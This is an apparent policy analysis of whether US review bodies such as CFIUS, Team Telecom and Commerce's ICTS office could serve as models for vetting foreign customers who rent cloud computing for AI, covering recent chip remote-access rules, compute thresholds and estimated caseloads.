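# CFIUS, Team Telecom and Commerce's ICTS office as models for vetting foreign cloud customers

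## The three review bodies and how a cloud customer differs from what they review

Three US government bodies review foreign involvement in the American economy for national security risks. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), under the Treasury, reviews foreign investments. Team Telecom, under the Justice Department, reviews foreign participation in telecommunications. The Commerce Department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (the ICTS office) reviews technology and services with links to foreign adversaries. None of the three decides which foreigners may rent American computing power for AI, though many of the agencies involved in these reviews have an interest in that decision. The question is whether those agencies should make it together, as they do for foreign investment.

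On November 15, 2026, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls and houses the ICTS office, released the most recent rule, which covers remote access to advanced chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. At least three parts of the government therefore helped produce a rule that only one of them administers. Whether they should also share decisions on individual customers depends on how the existing review bodies work and how closely a foreign cloud customer resembles what they review. A foreign cloud customer is a person or company that rents computing power from a cloud provider and is from outside the United States or has owners outside it.

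### What it means to rent a computer, and why governments worry

A cloud provider fills data centers with servers and rents out their use over the internet. In the most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. The customer doesn't buy, house or repair the machines. Servers for AI work carry specialised chips, and training a large model takes a great many of these chips working together.

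The proposals to vet these customers respond to two worries, the older of which is cyberattack. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule on customer identification (a provider's duty to establish who a customer is, often called "know your customer"). The bureau said foreign hackers had used American IaaS to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure, and could then move quickly to other rented servers. It attributed the government's difficulty in tracking them to the "temporary registration and ease of replacement" of such services. Resellers make tracking harder still, because a foreign company can buy capacity from a US provider and sell it on without keeping track of who its customers are. A legal demand from US investigators may then turn up no name.

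The newer concern is the training of powerful models. In its 2024 proposal, the bureau linked this closely to the first concern, warning that someone might rent a large cluster to train a model that assists or automates cyberattacks. The chip controls reflect a broader concern. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an effort since October 2022 to limit the access of companies headquartered in China to the computing power they need for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes.

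These worries concern rather different customers. A customer can run an attack from a few cheap machines, while one training a frontier model has to place an order so large that the provider can hardly overlook it.

### CFIUS

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS on May 7, 1975, by an executive order, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975). Its six members came from State, Treasury, Defense, Commerce and two White House economic posts, with Treasury in the chair. They were to analyse trends in foreign investment and advise on how foreign governments should consult Washington before making a major investment of their own. They were also to review investments that "might have major implications for United States national interests", but had no power to stop them.

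Congress added the power in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In 1988, amid concern over Japanese purchases of US defense-related firms, it passed the Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act. Section 721 of that act remains the legal basis for the reviews. In 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates proposed to buy the commercial operations of six US ports, Congress established the Committee in statute. In 2018, as attention to Chinese investment grew, it passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The reviews had covered deals that give a foreigner control of a US business, and the act extended them to some minority stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some purchases of land near military sites.

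CFIUS now has nine members: the Secretaries of the Treasury (who chairs), State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but supplies a threat analysis. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming.

CFIUS can clear a deal outright or subject to a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions that the companies accept. It can't forbid a deal, so it refers those cases to the President, who must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security and that no other law provides adequate authority to deal with the risk. Presidents have issued eleven such prohibitions since 1990. The closest to a data center case was a 2024 order against MineOne, a crypto-mining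 business, but the government's jurisdiction was based on the real estate, not on anyone's use of the computers.

A cleared deal receives a "safe harbor". According to CFIUS's annual report on 2025, this means that neither the Committee nor the President will reopen the deal except in special circumstances, such as a material misstatement by the parties or a material breach of their mitigation agreement. A non-notified transaction, one that the parties never submitted, has no such protection, and CFIUS can review it years later. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) also lists on-site inspections and restrictions on corporate governance among CFIUS's current powers, which go far beyond the observer role the committee had under Ford.

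### Team Telecom

Team Telecom existed for decades without a founding document. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecommunications companies, must judge whether a license serves the public interest, and it treats national security as part of that judgment. It asked the security departments for expert views. These informal reviews began in the 1990s, according to Pillsbury's *Executive Order Establishes New Committee to Review Foreign Investment in Communications Companies* (2020). "Team Telecom" was a nickname, which the FCC used in 2020 for the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense.

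President Trump formalized the arrangement on April 4, 2020, with *Executive Order 13913* (2020). The Attorney General is the chair, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. Eleven other officials, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, serve as advisors. They have a say mainly when the members want to recommend a refusal, a revocation or conditions outside the standard set.

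The committee reviews applications involving foreign ownership that the FCC refers to it. The Department of Justice's Q&A page, *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, lists applications to provide international telecommunications service, to land an undersea cable on US territory, to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters and wireless carriers, and to transfer an existing authorization or cable license to a new owner. The members can also decide by majority vote to review a license that the FCC has already granted.

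In all these cases, Team Telecom advises the FCC, which makes the decision. Trump established the committee under the President's general authority, not a specific statute, and its advice has force because the FCC controls licenses. Team Telecom negotiates mitigation agreements, but it can't punish a company that breaks one, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026). It has to persuade the FCC to act, whereas CFIUS and the ICTS office can enforce their own terms.

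### The ICTS office

Commerce's ICTS office, the youngest of the three, is an office within one department rather than a committee. Its authority goes back to May 15, 2019, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 (Federal Register, 2019). He declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in information and communications technology, and gave the Secretary of Commerce powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings in foreign property during such an emergency.

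The Secretary may prohibit a transaction, or allow it subject to mitigation, when two conditions hold together:

- The technology or service comes from someone under the ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary.
- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage to technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

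Before deciding, the Secretary has to consult nine other officials, from the Treasury Secretary to the chairman of the FCC. Nobody votes.

Commerce took longer to set up the ICTS office and its procedures. It issued an interim rule on January 19, 2021, the day before the first Trump administration ended, placed the office within BIS on March 15, 2022, and published final procedures in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). By August 2026, the office had imposed no new restrictions under the second Trump administration, according to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026).

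Commerce's ICTS office is the closest of the three bodies to the cloud. The 2021 rule defines information and communications technology and services to include cloud computing, and defines transactions to include ongoing activities such as managed services. The bureau's page *Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS)* also lists Executive Order 13984, the 2021 order behind the proposal on customer identification, among the office's duties. That order provides a separate, narrower power to act against accounts that hackers use.

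The main power, though, covers adversary-linked suppliers rather than customers. If an American business rents servers from a Chinese-owned provider, the Secretary can step in if the risk is high enough. When a Chinese company rents servers from an American provider, there is still a foreign interest and perhaps a risk, but the supplier is American, so the transaction does not meet the first condition as the order words it.

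| | CFIUS | Team Telecom | ICTS office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of review | An investment deal | A telecommunications license | A product or service from an adversary-linked supplier |
| Legal basis | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | Executive Order 13913, with the FCC's licensing power | Emergency economic powers, through Executive Order 13873 |
| Who takes part | Nine members; Treasury chairs | Three members and eleven advisors; the Attorney General chairs | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting nine officials |
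| Who can refuse | The President | The FCC | The Commerce Secretary |
| Own power to enforce conditions | Yes | No | Yes |

### A deal, a license, a product and a customer

Each of these objects gives the government leverage. The parties to a deal want to close it and want the legal certainty that clearance brings. A carrier can't lawfully offer its service without the license. A product has a maker, and a single ban can cover every copy offered for sale.

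A foreign cloud customer has a continuing relationship with a provider, which can start in minutes without a closing date or an application to a government official. This gives reviewers much less to act on. When Commerce asked in 2021 how providers check identity, commenters replied that there was no uniform practice, but that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reported in its 2024 proposal.

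A cloud customer's account can also grow from one server in March to a large cluster in June. The provider can see this growth because the amount of computing is part of the order, so it can apply a size threshold without looking at the customer's code or data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) makes this argument. The remote-access rule in force since November 19, 2026 also depends on a threshold of computing power, and it covers later changes in use.

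A customer's purpose is harder to verify. The same 2023 paper says that a provider can ask customers what they plan to do but will struggle to check the answer. Training a model and running a finished one both take intensive computing, and some providers sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives a more optimistic assessment. Providers already collect data for billing and maintaining the service, perhaps including measurements of chip and memory use, which might let them classify a job without reading its contents. Customers could disguise their work from some of these checks, though doing so would probably reduce performance. On this evidence, a provider can know how much computing a customer uses and may be able to guess what kind of job it is, but can't tell from chip measurements whom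 the resulting model is for.

A cloud provider and its customer can also end their relationship without much loss to either. A hacker who loses an account can open another, whereas a company that the president orders to sell a US business loses that business.

A cloud customer's use of the service may change after agencies approve the customer. Existing reviews can also involve continuing oversight. Team Telecom may reopen old telecommunications licenses, and CFIUS monitors some companies for years after their deals close. But CFIUS can offer a safe harbor, a promise to leave a cleared deal alone, because a closed deal is fairly fixed. A cloud customer given the same promise could multiply its order tenfold and switch from running models to training them, all without making a misstatement or breaking a condition. The clearance would mean very little unless it limited size and use.

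Large customers are a partial exception. An order for enough chips to train a frontier model is big, visible to the provider and worth some paperwork to both sides. In those respects, it is more like a deal than an ordinary account. The case for joint review therefore starts out stronger for concerns about frontier training than for cyberattacks, where a dangerous customer may be small and leave within days.

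Four tests run through the comparison from here on:

- Speed. Can several agencies reach an answer while the customer still wants the computing? Commenters on the 2021 consultation warned that restrictions might simply push foreign customers to providers with headquarters abroad, and a long wait could do the same.
- Consistency. Two similar customers should get the same answer, whichever agency takes the lead.
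- Mitigation agreements. The existing bodies write conditions for companies with US operations, officers and something to lose. It is an open question whether similar conditions would hold a customer whose only tie to the country is an account, or whether they would have to bind the provider instead.
- Security results. Filings, investigations and penalties are measures of activity. What matters is whether the reviews prevented harm, and outsiders will find that the hardest of the four to judge, since the law obliges CFIUS to keep what companies tell it confidential, usually including the fact that they filed at all.

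## Rules that already apply to foreign cloud customers

Commerce now makes nearly all of the decisions about vetting foreign cloud customers. If several agencies shared the vetting, they would take over some of those decisions and add others that nobody makes now. In January 2024 Commerce proposed rules on customer identification, which it appears never to have finished, and in November 2026 it extended its export controls on AI chips to some remote access. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce go further.

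An older power belongs to the Treasury, which can put a foreign person on its sanctions list. American companies may then not provide that person with cloud computing or anything else. This works only against a target the Treasury has already identified.

### The customer identification proposal

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed Commerce to write rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also called for rules that would let Commerce use "special measures" to restrict or cut off particular foreigners, or accounts in particular countries. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal that covered both and added a duty to report on the training of large models.

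The duty to identify customers would have covered accounts of any size, including free trials. A provider would have needed a written program for identifying foreign customers. It would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and the identity of the owners behind a company. American providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers had similar programs. Commerce could have exempted a provider with a good enough program against abuse of its servers.

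The reports on model training came from a different order, the one on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a transaction that could let a foreigner train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order set a provisional cut-off of more than 10^26 operations in training, on a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so such a cluster would have needed around 100,000 H100s.

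Officials would have judged individual customers mainly through the special measures. Commerce would first have needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person had a pattern of obtaining or reselling American IaaS for cyberattacks, or that a significant number of people in a country were doing so. Before acting, it would have had to consult State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, and weigh the security benefit against the burden on American providers and legitimate business. All of them also take part in CFIUS. Joint review of cloud customers has therefore existed on paper since 2021, although Commerce would make the final decision.

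Commerce can't impose special measures yet, because Executive Order 13984 bars them until 180 days after the final identification rules come out. The comment period on the proposed rules closed in April 2024, and no final rules appear to have followed. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the training reports. The ICTS office is still responsible for Executive Order 13984, but American providers still have no duty under it to identify their foreign customers.

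### Why export controls missed rented chips

Export controls mostly govern the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also took the view that no export occurred if foreigners could use a program on American servers remotely but couldn't download it or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

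This mattered little until Commerce began restricting AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply the most advanced chips to a company with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, Commerce's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. Exporters began to doubt that the requirement still applied after Commerce gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied at "all destinations outside the United States".

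A Chinese company therefore needed a license to install its own advanced chips in a Malaysian data center, but not to rent the same chips from the data center's owner.

Commerce dealt with a small part of this problem in January 2026 through conditions on some chip licenses. Applicants had to show that the recipient of the chips would check its customers rigorously enough to keep out unauthorized remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security also required a list of remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a parent company there. The bureau and "reviewing agencies" would use these records in deciding on the license. Several agencies may therefore already review the names of cloud customers together, but only when someone applies for a license for the hardware, so the list is of little use for identifying people who log in months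 later.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence". Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

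The rule is an end-use control, so whether a license is required depends on what someone will do with the chips, not on the rental itself.

Anyone who exports covered chips from the United States, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country may need a license. The cloud customer never applies for it. The control also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. It has no minimum share of American content, so a covered American chip remains under control inside a foreign-made machine. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. The rule applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Johnson's report wrongly places the affected data centers in the embargoed countries themselves.

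The requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center providing a significant volume of computing to covered customers. Under the export regulations, being aware of a high probability that this will happen counts as knowledge. The bureau can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so not asking does not protect a supplier. The rule also requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks of direct and indirect ownership. As a result, a data center in Malaysia with American chips now has a stronger legal reason to identify its Chinese customers than one in Virginia does.

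**Which customers are covered.** A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group is covered even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. A Singapore company one-third owned by Chinese investors seems not to be, though the due diligence would have to identify that stake.

Applying that test can require judgment, because where a company is headquartered can be a matter of opinion. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a Singapore company, while Johnson, writing the same day, calls it Chinese. A supplier that misjudges where a customer is headquartered may have broken the law.

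A volume of computing is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer across linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the bureau might count those sites together, and whether to separate computing for covered customers from the rest.

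A data center may lawfully import chips for European customers and later win a large Chinese customer. It needs a license at that point, and so does anyone else who makes the transfer, even if they had no part in the original sale. The provision depends on the operator noticing the change in use and coming forward.

**Existing services.** A data center that was already serving covered customers above the threshold before publication has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The requirement is to "obtain" a license, so applying by the deadline may not be enough. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also finds "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments. An operator that applies may therefore be describing to the bureau a service whose past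 legality is in dispute, which could discourage applications.

The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same threat. But chips used to rank products can also train a language model, so the exception relies partly on customers truthfully reporting how they use the chips.

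License applications under the rule get a case-by-case review. The rule also added a separate license requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia may import chips under it and still need a license to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer.

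### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second by Nvidia's specifications, not counting a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the advertised figure. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figure leads to the same result, since the chip does half as many operations of twice the length. Then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

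A covered customer reaches the threshold at about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the number falls to about 334 chips. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will apply to orders of fewer and fewer chips.

This is about 1/130 of the cluster size in Biden's 2023 order. It is also small beside the largest training clusters, but it is enough to do serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips and the same peak speed for this kind of work. That cluster would have been 2.7 times the threshold. A customer with 757 H100s could stay under the threshold and do the same amount of computing in about five months, while DeepSeek needed less than two. The threshold would therefore have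 slowed DeepSeek down without preventing it from training the model. Developers have since trained much larger models, which would be delayed longer.

TPP measures computing capacity, not how long a customer uses it. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 320 times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a day, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

It is also not entirely clear whose computing counts toward the total. Morrison Foerster's account refers to computing provided "to or for companies" in the plural, which suggests adding up all the covered customers in a data center. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would together trigger the requirement, but a single company that rented 500 from each of two unconnected providers would not if neither provider had other covered customers. The second case matters more for running finished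 models than for training them, because splitting a training run between distant sites is technically awkward. The bureau could clarify how it counts computing after the comment period, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for comments.

### Chips inside the United States

The phrase "wherever located" is better read as not covering a data center in Virginia. The license requirement depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a country, and the export regulations define such a transfer as a change of use or user within a *foreign* country. When Nvidia sells chips to an American provider for use in Virginia, and the provider rents them to a company in Beijing, none of the three has taken place.

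The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanations also suggest that the rule covers only data centers abroad. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", its background section describes computing power in "foreign data centers", and the bureau announced it as a response to arrangements involving "data centers in third countries". Wiley also refers to "certain foreign data center activities" and concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it. None of these passages is an outright statement that American sites are exempt, and a cautious provider might want one.

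If this reading is right, a Chinese company that wants to use 2,000 H100s for a lawful civilian project triggers a license requirement if the chips are in Kuala Lumpur, but not if they are in Virginia. The threats the bureau cites to justify the rule, such as better weapons and cyber-espionage, don't depend on where the servers are. There is still a case for the difference, because American courts and investigators can demand an American data center's records or have it shut off an account. But they need a reason to look, and the identification rule that was supposed to help supply one is unfinished.

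A narrower control applies within the United States. In May 2025, the bureau warned that Americans may need a license to support AI model training for companies from D:5 countries if they know the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

### Who wrote the rule, and who applies it

A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was surprised that the Treasury and the National Security Council had a role in writing the rule, telling Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Their role does not show that the government already handles remote access jointly, because they helped write the rule only once, while applying it requires a series of decisions on individual data centers.

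The usual arrangements give the Treasury no regular role in that second job. Under a 1995 executive order, Commerce refers license applications to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and disagreements go up through a series of committees. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to add countries to the five that now need a license, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and the rule doesn't mention the Treasury in that process. The Treasury may well have an informal say.

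### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. The bill would extend the bureau's authority to foreigners' remote access to items under the export regulations, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The law firm attributes the House's passage of the bill partly to the recent chip controls, which drew attention to what many saw as a gap in the bureau's powers. The Senate appears not to have voted on it yet.

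The bill would let the bureau regulate a cloud customer's access to chips directly. Under the November rule, it can restrict the customer only indirectly, by regulating whoever ships the chips or changes their use. The change would matter most for chips inside the United States. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, but it is still subject to the export regulations, as nearly everything in the country is, so the bureau could require a license before a foreigner used it from abroad.

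Explicit authority from Congress could also make the existing rule harder to challenge in court. The bureau maintained for years that its regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity, and a data center operator could cite that position against the November rule.

The bill would not restrict anyone by itself. The bureau would still have to decide which customers need a license, for how much computing and for what purposes, and whether other agencies have input.

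### What officials still have to decide

Much of the current system leaves officials nothing to share. The threshold is a number. Companies apply the headquarters test and the recommender exception themselves in the first instance, and risk a penalty if they get them wrong. And for an ordinary foreign customer who wants a large cluster inside the United States, no official makes a decision at all, so a joint review there would need new authority. Existing rules and orders leave these matters to official judgment:

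- Whether to license chips for a foreign data center that will serve covered customers above the threshold, and on what conditions.
- Whether to let a data center begin such a service with chips it already has, or continue one that it started before November 19, 2026.
- Whether to license advanced chips for the five countries with a higher risk of diversion, and which countries to add to them.
- Whether the remote users listed in a chip license application under the January 2026 rule are acceptable.
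- How to respond to a country that tolerates evasion. The November rule mentions import restrictions, new license requirements and export bans on the people involved.
- Whom to put on the Treasury's sanctions list.
- Which foreign customers or countries to place under special measures, and which providers to exempt from customer identification, if Commerce ever completes the 2024 proposal.

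## What starts a review, and how many cloud cases there would be

CFIUS learns about most of its cases from the parties, Team Telecom from the FCC, and the ICTS office from other agencies or its own research. None of these routes, as they currently work, would bring in many foreign cloud customers. An agency that wanted to review those customers would have to choose what triggers a review, and that choice would largely determine how many cases it got.

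### How cases reach CFIUS

Most filing with CFIUS is voluntary. The parties to a deal can submit a notice, which leads to a full review, or a declaration, which is shorter and gets a quicker assessment. In its report on 2025, CFIUS counted 207 notices and 140 declarations. It cleared 92 of the declarations without a full notice, asked for one in 36 cases, and told the parties in another 11 that it couldn't reach a conclusion. The parties withdrew the remaining declaration.

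The parties to a deal must file when a foreign government has a substantial interest in a buyer that is taking a substantial stake in a sensitive US business. They must also file for some investments in companies with critical technology, generally when the company would need a US license to export that technology to the investor. The parties said that 51 of the 140 declarations were mandatory. The link to export licensing is a precedent for the cloud, where a similar rule could require a review whenever a customer rents chips that it couldn't buy without a license.

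CFIUS can also open a case on a non-notified transaction if a member agency has reason to believe that the deal falls under the Committee's authority and may raise security concerns. In 2025 the Committee identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90. The Treasury then opened official inquiries into 62 transactions and requested a filing for nine. Parties to two more deals filed after hearing from officials but before getting a formal request. The published figures don't show why the Committee didn't investigate more of the thousands. Most may have been harmless or outside its authority, or the staff may not have had the capacity to pursue more.

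This system would work less well for cloud customers. Companies file voluntarily because they want a safe harbor, which would be worth little to a cloud customer. Unreported customers would also be much harder to find than unreported deals. CFIUS finds those deals through tips, news stories, commercial databases, classified reporting and referrals from other agencies, and acquisitions tend to show up in these sources. A company that rents 2,000 chips need not tell anyone except the provider, so the best evidence would be in the provider's billing records, and the government would need a reporting duty to see those routinely.

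CFIUS reviews a few deals in the cloud business. In 2025, six notices and two declarations involved target companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. Those cases concerned who would own the company, not who rents its machines.

### How cases reach Team Telecom and the ICTS office

Team Telecom doesn't have to search for new applicants, because anyone who wants to land an undersea cable in the United States must by law apply to the FCC. Under referral rules from 2020, the FCC generally sends Team Telecom the applications that show reportable foreign ownership, which usually means a foreign owner with at least 10 percent of the equity or votes. Applicants also send Team Telecom their answers directly to standard questions about their owners, ties to foreign entities, finances, compliance with the law, services and networks.

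Team Telecom's questions would be easier to adapt to the cloud than its referral process. A provider could give every large customer the same questionnaire, which would give reviewers comparable files. But there is no cloud license, so the provider would have to refer cases to reviewers, as the FCC does for telecom.

Under its rules, the FCC also doesn't normally refer an applicant again if the agencies cleared it without conditions in the previous 18 months and it has no new reportable foreign owners. This makes sense for a carrier, whose risk depends heavily on who owns it. But a cloud customer can keep the same owners for 18 months and rent 20 times as many chips, so a similar exemption would need a limit on growth.

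The ICTS office has no queue of applicants. The Commerce Secretary can open a review at another agency's request or on the Secretary's own initiative, including based on information from private parties. The special measures in the 2024 proposal would start in much the same way. This lets the office limit its caseload to what its staff can handle. The approach works for a customer that intelligence agencies already suspect, but a committee relying on it would never hear about a well-disguised customer.

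### Nationality and ownership as triggers

The details a provider can collect don't prove a customer's nationality, because the customer can connect through a server in another country and pay through a local subsidiary.

Which customers the rule covers also depends on how it defines a US person. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a definition that included any company organized under American law and any person located in the United States. A Beijing group's Delaware subsidiary would therefore count as American, and so would a Chinese citizen opening an account in Chicago. The proposal partly addressed the subsidiary by requiring providers to check its "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 percent of it. A foreign beneficial owner would have brought the account under the rule.

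Ownership tests differ widely in which owners they identify. Suppose a Singapore start-up's founder lives in Shenzhen and holds 30 percent, and three Chinese funds hold 15 percent each, so Chinese investors own three quarters of the company. Team Telecom's 10 percent test would identify all four. The 25 percent test would identify the founder but not the funds, unless someone behind a fund had substantial control. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on whether a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in a covered country, and this start-up appears to have neither there.

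Resellers are harder still. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's suspected customers are Chinese companies that use its American chips remotely. A check on Megaspeed's address would show only Singapore. Commerce said in 2024 that it couldn't estimate how many foreign companies resell American cloud services, because only the providers had that information.

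### Computing and purpose as triggers

Computing is much easier to observe. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. It recommends setting the threshold in total operations, whereas the November 2026 rule sets it in TPP, a measure of capacity.

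The two measures apply to different customers. The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's AI order also appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than that, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A customer that rents 758 H100s, about the November rule's threshold, and gets 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A threshold in total operations would not apply to this customer for a decade, and would then apply even if the customer had never trained a large model. Such a threshold therefore needs to count operations over a fixed period, such as a quarter.

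Both measures miss small-scale hackers and customers that split their work among several providers. The 2023 paper says providers would have to cooperate to prevent such evasion, and recommends that the government explain how they can share information without breaking antitrust law.

A customer's purpose is closest to what the government cares about, but providers struggle to verify it. The law firm DWT (2024) explains that the 2024 proposal would have required a report on model training only when a provider had "knowledge" of it. Commerce asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a customer was training a model. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from i2Coalition, a trade group for companies that run the internet's infrastructure, argues that providers should be able to rely on their customers' certifications about AI models. That would make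 compliance cheap, and a false certification might help prosecutors later. But a purpose trigger that relied on certifications would miss customers who lied, so the committee would review only honest ones.

It therefore seems best to start with the amount of computing, which providers can measure for every customer, and to investigate ownership only for customers above the threshold. It is feasible to check the ultimate owners of a few hundred companies, but not of every foreign account. Reviewers would then ask about purpose only after a review had started.

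### How many foreign accounts there are

In its cost analysis of the 2024 proposal, the Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the rules would affect 25 to 1,837 American companies. The 25 are a core group of cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, although Commerce thought most of them probably didn't resell cloud services.

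Commerce then assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that were subject to the rule, and that 20 to 1,837 companies would have to set up an identification program. Multiplying these gives the range:

- Low: 20 × 100 = 2,000 new accounts a year
- High: 1,837 × 1,000 = 1,837,000 new accounts a year

The high figure is about 900 times the low one, so the analysis is of little use for predicting a future committee's workload. The low figure looks much too low, given that Amazon's cloud business alone advertises millions of customers around the world. The high figure is based on treating small telephone resellers as if they were all busy cloud companies. A middle case of 25 providers with 1,000 new accounts each would give 25,000 a year, though that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

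Commerce expected a manager at the provider to spend about 20 minutes per account on an identity check, which is a different kind of work from a security review by several departments.

### How many customers rent large clusters

There appears to be no public count of foreign customers above 12,000,000 TPP or any similar threshold. The best available clue is a sum of money. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the November rule has delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. Turning that into a number of customers takes several assumptions:

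- An H100, or the equivalent in newer chips, rents for $2 an hour.
- Contracts run for three years.
- The average customer above the threshold rents five times the threshold amount.
- Foreign customers of all nationalities are four times as numerous as those whose business the rule disrupted.

The last of these is little more than a guess. At $2 an hour, 758 chips cost about $13.3 million a year. Five times that amount for three years comes to about $199 million, so $12.58 billion would represent about 63 customers:

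12,580 ÷ 199 ≈ 63

Multiplying by four gives roughly 250 foreign customers above the threshold. That number would fall to about 60 if the average customer rented 20 times the threshold amount, and rise to nearly 1,300 if the average were at the threshold.

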